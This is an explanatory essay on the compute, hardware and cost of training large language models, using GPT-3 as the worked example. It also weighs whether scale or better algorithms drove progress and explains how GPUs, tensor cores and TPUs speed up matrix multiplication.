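# Scale, specialised hardware and the cost of training large language models

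## What it takes to train a language model, with GPT-3 as the example

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write essays, answer questions and produce computer code by repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the passage. Building such a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on many specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement in language models came from more arithmetic and how much from better methods. They also give very different figures for what the arithmetic costs, often because they are pricing different things.

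OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a good example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports its size, its training data and the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Newer models have far surpassed GPT-3, but it is still a common baseline for claims about how cheap training has become.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

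A language model is essentially a very long formula, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. They start out random, and training sets their values. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2023), in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, assumes about 1.4 tokens per English word. At that rate, the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3 equal roughly 1.8 million 300-page books.

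OpenAI took most of this text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it from 45 terabytes (compressed) down to 570 gigabytes. The company added a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. It trained GPT-3 on the whole of Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered crawl, because Brown and colleagues preferred to repeat text they judged to be better.

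Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model receives a stretch of text, up to 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures its error. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average it over many tokens. Giving the right token a probability of one half produces a loss of 0.69, one tenth produces 2.30, and complete certainty produces zero. The training software then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3 went through roughly 100,000 such updates, most of them on batches of 3.2 million tokens.

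### Why training takes six operations per parameter per token

GPT-3 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 96 layers that process the text one after another. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Each layer changes that list mainly by multiplying it by matrices, which are large tables of parameters. Some of these matrices are used for "attention", the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest work on each token separately.

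*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in these matrices as 12 × layers × width² for a transformer of the usual proportions, where the width is the length of each token's list. For GPT-3, that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion. Almost every parameter is therefore in a matrix, and almost all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

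This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. To multiply a list by a matrix, a chip multiplies each parameter in the matrix by one number from the list and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Passing one token forward through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP.

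Learning also requires a backward pass, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers. At each matrix the software needs to know how the loss would change if the parameters changed, since that determines the update. It also needs to know how the loss would change if the numbers entering the matrix changed, since the calculation for the layer before depends on it. Each of these is a matrix multiplication about as large as the forward one, so together they take four FLOP per parameter. With D for the number of training tokens, the total is

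training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute here means the total number of FLOP used to train the model. For GPT-3 the rule gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues did the same calculation with the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and published a total of 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Some writers express this as 3,640 petaFLOP-days, where one petaFLOP-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

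The rule leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, because that amount depends on the length of the passage and not on the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it is typically less than 10 percent of the total. For GPT-3 the share appears to be smaller, between 1 and 2 percent by Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

Engineers still use the rule, but for newer models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number of active parameters. Both *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, count N this way. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, so its N is the total number of parameters.

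### From compute to days

An accelerator is a chip designed to do many arithmetic operations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA V100 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A single V100 running continuously at that speed would have needed about 80 years to train GPT-3.

The model also would not have fitted on one chip. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda calculated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that the parameters alone would take up 700 gigabytes, at four bytes each, when the largest memory on a single GPU was 48 gigabytes. Developers therefore use a cluster, many accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can train one model together. OpenAI divided both the individual matrices and the sequence of layers among the chips.

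The time a run takes follows from a simple division:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run uses for useful model arithmetic. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time moving numbers in and out of memory and waiting for one another. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that matrix multiplications and similar operations made up 99.8 percent of the FLOP in training one layer of BERT, an earlier language model, but only 61 percent of the running time. Much of the remaining time went to operations that do very little arithmetic but move a lot of data.

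The usual account of GPT-3's training is that it took 10,000 V100s 14.8 days. It comes from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a study by researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley. Since 14.8 days are about 1.28 million seconds, the implied utilisation is

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 125 × 10¹² × 1.28 × 10⁶) ≈ 0.20

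So the chips did useful work at about a fifth of their peak speed. This calculation is circular, because the training time it uses was itself calculated from the chips' speed. OpenAI had told Patterson and colleagues that each V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, which is 20 percent of the peak of 125 trillion. They divided the published compute by that speed and by 10,000 chips to get 14.8 days. The speed was measured, but the accuracy of the training time depends on the number of chips being right.

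OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, training tokens, total compute and type of chip, but not the number of chips. It said only that it had used "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores. The announcement did not mention GPT-3, the type of GPU or a price, and the company withheld the full specifications, according to The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020).

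NVIDIA's short post *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model* connects GPT-3 to the supercomputer by describing one after the other, but it does not state that the model occupied the whole machine. Patterson and colleagues took their figure of 10,000 chips from this post. OpenAI wrote of only part of a cluster, so the real number may have been smaller. With 5,000 chips at the same speed per chip, the run would have lasted about a month.

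Total chip time is more certain, because calculating it takes only the published compute and the measured speed. It comes to about 148,000 V100-days, or a little over 400 V100-years. Outside estimates had to guess the speed, so their results depend heavily on the utilisation they assume. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy use of training, assumes that the chips ran at full peak speed and estimates about 28,000 GPU-days for GPT-3, less than a fifth of the figure based on OpenAI's measurement. Li assumed 28 trillion FLOP/s and got 355 GPU-years, which is fairly close to that figure.

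A utilisation of 20 percent was low even then. Patterson and colleagues' measurements imply 28 to 39 percent for four Google models, which ran on Google's own chips. Later runs vary widely. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, 128 of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips averaged 56 percent of peak. The Beam model's pretraining reached 21 percent in steady operation, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. These figures are only roughly comparable because the chips, models and counting methods differ, but they give no reason to think that utilisation rises steadily from year to year.

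### Four different costs

Run cost is the cost of the accelerator time for one training run, whether the developer rents the accelerators or charges the run a share of the cost of equipment it owns. GPT-3's training run took about 3.5 million V100-hours. Li's often repeated estimate of $4.6 million is a run cost, based on an assumed speed and rental price. The number of chips OpenAI used makes little difference to the run cost. Patterson and colleagues note that training for 2 weeks on 10,000 GPUs produces the same carbon emissions as training for 20 weeks on 1,000, and the same holds for hourly rent.

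Cluster cost is the cost of buying and installing the whole cluster, whatever anyone later trains on it, and a cluster outlasts the run. If Microsoft's machine had a working life of four years, a run of 14.8 days on all of it would have used up about 1 percent of that life. Comparing the cluster cost of 2020 with the run cost of today would then show a roughly hundredfold fall in price even if chips had not improved.

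Neither figure includes the salaries, smaller experiments and failed attempts involved in developing a model. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 for the same paper, which by its own figures add about 14 percent to the compute used for the large one. That is a minimum, since it excludes anything the company tried but did not publish. Patterson and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever report the full cost of development. In one project they cite, exploration took about as much computation as the final training.

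Interruptions to training can add much more to the cost. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, on 1,024 GPUs. Liu reports that the work took three months, although the training that counted towards the final model would have taken about 33 days, and infers that restarts can double or triple the computing bill. At this scale, developers may also leave mistakes uncorrected. OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, but did not retrain the model because of the expense.

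Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 350 billion for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues estimate that generating 100 pages uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents of electricity. Training happens once, but the compute spent running the model grows with use. By the 6ND rule, it overtakes the training compute when the model has processed three times as many tokens as it saw in training, which for GPT-3 means 900 billion. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that running models already made up 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work.

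### The two claims

Two widely held claims rely on these quantities. The first is that scale drove recent progress in machine learning. On this view, developers used far more training compute, which chips built for matrix multiplication made affordable, and better algorithms mattered much less. The second is that the cluster needed to train a model like GPT-3 now costs a small fraction of what it did in 2020.

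If training "a model like GPT-3" means repeating the same 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, only cheaper hardware and better utilisation can lower the price. If it means matching GPT-3's performance by any method, better algorithms and data can lower the price too, and whatever part of the fall they account for is evidence against the claim that nearly all progress in language models came from scale.

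## The argument that scale, not better algorithms, drove progress

The case for scale has four premises: the core methods of machine learning are decades old; performance improves predictably as training compute grows; training compute has grown by many orders of magnitude; and newer algorithms either made little difference or mainly helped researchers use more compute. If all four are true, compute is the only ingredient that changed enough to explain the results. Proponents of this argument disagree about parts of it, and some accept only a weaker conclusion.

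The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error). Sutton looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed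 have to rely on their own knowledge, which helps at first and then stops helping, while computers keep getting much faster.

Sutton chose cases in which the computation-heavy approach won, and did not count those in which it failed. His essay also compares two kinds of algorithm, since search and learning are algorithms too. He recommends them because they keep improving as computation grows. One can agree with him and still think that better algorithms contributed a great deal.

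### The core methods are old

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with gradient descent and backpropagation, both decades old. Gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step during training, dates from the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy's work in 1847. Backpropagation, the method used in the backward pass, became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

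In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, Gwern draws the boldest conclusion from this continuity, that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Gwern considered GPT-3's design obsolete and its training crude, since the model was trained only to predict the next token of web text. Yet it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability that nobody had built in and that GPT-2, its smaller predecessor, mostly lacked.

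The principle of adjusting parameters by gradient descent has not changed since 1986, but most of the parts that made it practical to train a 96-layer network on web text were less than ten years old when OpenAI used them. The transformer dates from 2017. The attention mechanism it relies on and Adam, the version of gradient descent used for GPT-3, both date from 2014.

### Loss falls predictably as compute grows

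A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early example in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. They trained many transformers of different sizes and found that, if developers choose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss is about

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

where C is the training compute in petaFLOP-days. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOP-days, the bracket comes to about 85,000, and raising that to the power 0.050 gives a loss of 1.76. Brown and colleagues later fitted a similar curve to GPT-3 and its smaller versions, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, which gives 1.73. The two teams measured loss on different text, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, the trend continued for about two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments with only small deviations. Gwern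 had expected it to flatten by about 100 billion parameters, judging by other large models of the time, and was surprised that it did not.

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The argument therefore depends on its third premise, because a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute would not have changed much.

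Loss is also only an indirect measure of what people care about. Gwern points out that GPT-3's scores on the standard language benchmarks would not have led anyone to expect the variety of things it could write. The curve predicted how well GPT-3 would guess the next token, but not which abilities would appear.

The formula also could not hold indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it would conflict with their separate formula for data at around 10,000 petaFLOP-days, only about three times GPT-3's compute, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Developers have since used far more compute than that, partly by training on much more text for each parameter.

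A more basic problem with using scaling laws to decide between compute and algorithms is that their constants describe a particular method, and a better method has different constants. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but did worse on later ones. A smooth curve is good evidence that more compute improves a given kind of model, but researchers have to compare two curves to learn how much the change from one kind to another contributed.

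### Training compute grew about two-billion-fold

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, drew wide attention to the growth of training compute. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind presented in 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of deep learning. In OpenAI's data, training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every 3.4 months after that.

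Later figures show slower growth. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the compute used to train notable models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI had found growth of more than tenfold a year, but over a much shorter period and among results selected for using a lot of compute for their time. Estimates for a single model can also differ widely. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at about 1,860 petaFLOP-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI has listed it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times less. Most of the computing went into playing games to generate training data, so the two estimates may have counted different things.

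These are Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Original transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 43 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate in the database, roughly 3,000 times that of GPT-3. Compute therefore grew about 3.6-fold a year between the two models. That is somewhat slower than the general trend for frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at fivefold a year since 2020.

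The recent compute estimates are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. About half the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate. But even if the estimate for Astra is ten times too high, Astra used at least 300 times GPT-3's compute, so the premise still holds.

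It is less clear that cheap specialised chips were responsible. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and said better chips contributed less. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. AlexNet's developers used two GPUs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The number of chips therefore accounts for a factor of about 50,000 in the two-billion-fold increase. Faster chips, longer training and any change in utilisation must account for the remaining factor of 40,000.

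The most capable model is not always the one with the most training compute. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 although its final training run was smaller, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. By then, reinforcement learning after pretraining had become more important.

### What the new algorithms were for

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that GPT-3 made better algorithms "a bonus, not a necessity" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He recalled that around 2011 researchers lacked ideas more than machines, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. GPT-3 then showed that developers could make one kind of model better at many practical tasks just by training a larger version. Karpathy added that this might not last forever.

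In an essay written soon after GPT-4's release, Brian Chau called parallelisation, or doing many calculations at the same time, the most important way developers had improved AI. A chip can carry out many parts of a matrix multiplication at once, different chips can hold different parts of a model, and developers can divide the data among chips.

The transformer fits this description well. A recurrent network must finish processing one token before it can start the next. In training, the whole passage is available from the start, so a transformer can process every token at once while preventing each from drawing on later ones. For one of GPT-3's 2,048-token passages, this replaces 2,048 successive steps with a few large matrix multiplications in each layer. OpenAI's analysis describes a similar change in how developers used whole clusters. Between 2014 and 2016, dividing the data among more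 chips brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of very large runs. Much larger batches and other methods then increased the useful size of a run.

Many important algorithms helped researchers use more compute. Whether that supports the argument for scale depends partly on how credit is assigned. If a new method allows 10,000 chips to train one model when the old method could use only 100, both the method and the extra 9,900 chips appear responsible for the improvement. Crediting scale alone assumes what the argument is trying to prove. OpenAI instead named algorithms, data and compute as three separate drivers of progress, and said that more compute often complements better algorithms.

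OpenAI also listed influential papers that needed very little computing. The original transformer took 0.089 petaFLOP-days, an early attention model 0.018 and Adam less than 0.0007. GPT-3 took about 40,000 times as much as the original transformer. The amount of computing needed to find an idea is a poor guide to its value, and these ideas seem to have become more valuable as developers applied them to larger models.

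Chau's essay also shows how hard it is to predict future progress from the claim that scale drove past progress. He expected parallel hardware to become too expensive, concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow, and put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5 percent. Epoch AI has found no slowdown since then, as compute for frontier language models kept growing fivefold a year. The best scores on its index of capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Chau may have been right about parallelisation, but he underestimated how much companies would pay for it.

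### Objections to the Bitter Lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which disputed the idea that more computation and less built-in knowledge had always worked best. According to Bailey's summary in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), Brooks's main point was that search and learning succeeded only because people put a lot of ingenuity into designing them, so the famous successes were never pure search and learning.

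Image recognition is a good test case because people designed convolutional networks around the fact that objects look much the same wherever they are in a picture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so what it learns about an edge or an eye in one corner also works in the others. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

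A defender of Sutton can argue that convolution builds in very little knowledge compared with the elaborate hand-designed features that came before it. Sutton wants researchers to build in ways of discovering things rather than what they have already discovered, and convolution is arguably somewhere in between. Researchers have since shown that they can do without convolution too. Gwern cites the Vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its results are competitive with the best specialised designs when the dataset is large enough.

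I think this reply refutes the narrower objection, that vision systems need built-in knowledge about images. It does not answer Brooks's broader objection, because people also had to invent the transformer.

Moore's law is another weak point in Sutton's explanation, which relies on computation getting steadily cheaper. Chau notes that the doubling period for transistor density has lengthened repeatedly. Training compute nevertheless grew much faster than Moore's law after 2012, because developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. Sutton's account of the history therefore still holds, but larger budgets explain much of the growth that he attributed to falling prices. OpenAI warned in 2018 that cost would eventually limit this kind of growth.

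### Three meanings of "scale drove progress"

People who say that scale drove progress may mean that, by some accounting, it contributed the largest share of the improvement. They may instead mean that the results would not have happened without the extra compute, or that the extra compute would have produced them even with the old algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 came from increases in scale. OpenAI's analysis treats compute and algorithms as complements, which fits better with the claim that scale was necessary for progress. Gwern comes closest to claiming that scale was sufficient. Karpathy makes that claim only for the next step, in which developers take a method that already works and make the model larger.

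The share and sufficiency versions of the argument leave less credit for algorithms, but the necessity version does not, because a result can require both scale and better algorithms. Two thought experiments help distinguish these versions.

### 2012 algorithms on today's hardware

If scale was enough, a researcher with 2012 methods and a 2026 computing cluster should be able to build something like today's models.

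If Astra's training lasted 100 days, the cluster averaged about 1.1 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP/s, enough to do all of AlexNet's training arithmetic in 4 milliseconds. But it could not train AlexNet nearly that fast, because the training took about 840,000 updates, each on a batch of 128 images and each dependent on the one before. Fitting them into 4 milliseconds would allow 5 nanoseconds per update. Light travels only about a metre and a half in that time, so nearly all the hardware would have to sit idle.

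The researcher would therefore need a far larger network, far more data and much larger batches. In principle, none of that requires a new idea, but the methods of 2012 did not work at that scale. AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable parameters. Adding many more layers made networks harder to train until 2015, when researchers introduced residual connections, which let information skip layers.

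In 2012, the natural choice for a language model would have been an LSTM. Epoch AI lists one from that year at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so GPT-3 used about 18 million times as much compute. An LSTM trained with GPT-3's compute would surely be much better than any language model of 2012. But it would use the chips less efficiently than a transformer like GPT-3, because it processes tokens one at a time, and Kaplan and colleagues' comparison suggests that it would make poor use of long passages.

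Nobody seems to have trained one at GPT-3's scale, so it is hard to say how far short it would fall. Gwern gives some reasons to expect a smaller gap. Very simple fully connected networks do surprisingly well on many tasks when they are large, and the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick reported that his group's systems developed the ability to learn new tasks whatever their architecture, as long as they had memory and trained on related tasks. However, Karpathy recalls that in 2011 he would not have known how to use even ten times the compute. On balance, the claim that scale alone is enough looks false for the methods actually used in 2012, and fairly plausible for those of 2020 over the next few steps up in size.

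### Today's algorithms on 2012 hardware

One test of whether scale was necessary is to estimate how long older hardware would have taken to train a newer model. OpenAI assumed that the two GPUs used to train AlexNet ran at a third of their peak speed, or about one trillion useful FLOP/s. At that rate, the GPUs could have trained the original transformer in under three months. The hardware of 2012 was therefore good enough to show that the transformer worked, though researchers also needed computing power for the experiments that led to it.

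Repeating GPT-3's training on the same two GPUs would have taken about 9,500 years, and on 10,000 of them a little under two years. The second figure optimistically assumes that the larger cluster would be used as efficiently as the two GPUs, although in 2012 the software and networks for training on even a handful of GPUs were uncommon. Still, it suggests that the chips did not rule out a model like GPT-3. But nobody was willing to buy 10,000 of them, and no method could use them all efficiently.

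Better algorithms would shorten the time. If today's methods could match GPT-3 with a tenth of its compute, the 2012 cluster would need about ten weeks. Astra's estimated compute already reflects the algorithms of 2026, so the same 10,000 GPUs would still need about 5,700 years to train it.

The extra compute was therefore necessary for the frontier models of 2026. Whether it was necessary to reach GPT-3's level of performance depends on how much compute the newer algorithms save and how large a cluster one assumes was available in 2012. Matching GPT-3 with only the compute used to train AlexNet would require algorithms 660,000 times more efficient.

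### Why the shares are hard to define

The share version is the most common, but shares are hard to assign because the gains from compute and algorithms multiply. An algorithm's contribution is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Suppose that compute grows 1,000-fold and algorithms bring a tenfold gain. Together they are worth 10,000 times the original compute. Removing the extra compute would eliminate 99.9 percent of that total, and removing the better algorithms would eliminate 90 percent, so at least 90 percent of the credit could be given to either one.

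Taking logarithms removes the overlap. Compute contributes three factors of ten and algorithms one, so compute's share is 75 percent. This convention is reasonable, and the result does not depend on which improvement came first. But it works only if the algorithms bring the same gain at every scale.

Many probably do not. Take an invented algorithm that brings a twofold gain at the old level of compute and a 50-fold gain at 1,000 times that level. In units of the old algorithm's compute, the four combinations are worth:

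| | Old compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 1,000 |
| New algorithm | 2 | 50,000 |

If compute grows first, it multiplies the total by 1,000 and the algorithm then multiplies it by 50, so compute gets 64 percent of the credit on the logarithmic scale. If the algorithm comes first, it multiplies the total by only 2 and compute then multiplies it by 25,000, so compute gets 94 percent. The total grows 50,000-fold in either order. Averaging the two shares gives 79 percent, but that only splits the difference and does not show what caused the improvement.

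An estimate such as Epoch AI's two-thirds can still be useful if readers know the period it covers, the measure of performance and how it handles this interaction. It does not measure the fraction of progress that would have happened with compute alone.

The causes also affect each other over time. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so some of the progress credited to algorithms is due to cheaper or more plentiful chips. Conversely, a company has little reason to buy 100,000 GPUs until it has an algorithm that can use them.

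## How chips for matrix multiplication work

Chip designers can speed up matrix multiplication far more than most other kinds of computing, because a chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory.

### Arithmetic and memory

To multiply two n × n matrices, a chip matches each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Each of the n² results takes n multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is about 2n³ operations. But the chip only has to move 3n² numbers, reading 2n² and writing n². That is about 7 operations per number moved when n = 10, and more than 6,000 when n = 10,000. Adding two matrices takes a third of an operation per number moved, whatever their size.

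Reuse matters because moving numbers takes much more energy than calculating with them. In his talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives typical figures for an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from main memory, but 5 from a small memory beside the multiplier.

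Engineers measure reuse by arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a calculation performs for each byte it moves. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its memory bandwidth, the bytes its memory can deliver per second, gives the intensity below which its multipliers are idle part of the time while memory supplies data. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists NVIDIA's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its threshold is about 295 FLOP per byte.

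A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so multiplying two n × n matrices moves 6n² bytes, and the intensity is

2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3

This ratio reaches 295 when n is about 890. At n = 128, the H100 would need 4 nanoseconds for the arithmetic and 29 for the memory traffic. At n = 8,192, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic only 0.12 milliseconds, so the multipliers can stay busy.

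In a language model, one matrix holds parameters and the other has a row of numbers for each token. When there are few tokens compared with the width of the parameter matrix, nearly all the traffic comes from loading parameters, and the intensity is roughly the number of tokens. An H100 therefore has to process about 300 tokens together to keep its multipliers busy. In training, a single 2,048-token passage is more than enough. But when a chip generates text for one user, one token at a time, it uses each parameter it loads for only one multiplication and one addition, and its multipliers are idle more than 99 percent of the time. This is one reason companies process many users' requests together.

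Large matrices do not fit in the fast memory next to the multipliers, so software divides the result into blocks called tiles. The chip keeps a tile's running totals near the multipliers while strips of the two input matrices stream through. For a tile of b × b numbers, each step loads 2b numbers and performs 2b² FLOP. At two bytes per number, the intensity is b ÷ 2 FLOP per byte. To keep its multipliers busy, an H100 would need tiles about 600 numbers on a side if each tile loaded its data separately.

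The most efficient standard tiles in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* are only 256 by 128, with an intensity of 85. Tiles this small can work because the chip processes many at once and neighbouring tiles use the same rows or columns, so a cache shared across the chip can supply much of the data without another read from main memory.

Faster multipliers don't speed up operations that memory already limits. In a training presentation for engineers, NVIDIA gives the example of a model whose multiplications become six times faster, but the whole model runs less than twice as fast.

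### CPUs, GPUs, tensor cores and TPUs

A central processing unit, or CPU, has to run almost any program quickly. Much of its circuitry is therefore used to fetch and decode instructions, predict which ones come next and keep data it is likely to need close by. In one of Dally's examples, a CPU instruction that performs an addition uses 250 picojoules of energy, of which the addition itself uses 0.032.

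A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. They do not predict which instructions will come next, but they still use about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the product to a total takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

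NVIDIA introduced tensor cores with the V100 in 2017 to spread each instruction's energy overhead over more arithmetic. One instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules. The overhead is still 30 picojoules, but it is spread over 128 operations, so it falls from 15 picojoules per operation to about 0.25.

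The V100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2019) lists 15.7 trillion FLOP/s for the chip's 5,120 general cores and 125 trillion for its 640 tensor cores. Part of this eightfold difference arises because the tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers, while the general cores' figure is for 32-bit arithmetic. The general cores carry out the model's operations other than matrix multiplication.

Google had already gone further with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres. It designed and installed the first TPU in 15 months (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). That version only ran trained models, but later ones also train them.

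The first TPU is built around a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers. Each cell of the grid holds one parameter. Input numbers enter from the left, one per row. In every clock cycle, a cell multiplies the number from its left by its own parameter and adds the product to a running total from the cell above. It then passes the total down and the input number to the right. Each total that leaves the bottom of the grid is the sum of 256 products. Because each input passes through all 256 columns, the chip uses it 256 times after reading it once.

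Engineers call this a systolic array, because data moves through it in a regular rhythm. According to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), a grid k cells wide takes k steps to load its parameters and another 3k to multiply two k × k matrices. That makes 1,024 steps for the TPU, although its multipliers could do the arithmetic in 256 if they were all always busy. Sending in a long, unbroken stream of rows recovers most of the lost time, and the TPU also loads the next set of parameters in the background. NVIDIA's tensor cores work in a broadly similar way, but both matrices move through the array.

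The control circuits take up 2 percent of the first TPU. The chip can perform up to 92 trillion operations per second, compared with 2.6 trillion for the 18-core Intel CPU in the same data centres. On Google's workload, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and an NVIDIA GPU of the time.

The TPU was also hard to keep supplied with data. To reach full speed, it had to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of parameters it loaded, and memory limited the speed of four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested. They calculated that the TPU would have run three times as fast with the GPU's faster memory.

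### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that holds its digits. The usual 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. The 16-bit format FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, enough for about three digits. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has the same 8 exponent bits as the 32-bit format but only 7 fraction bits.

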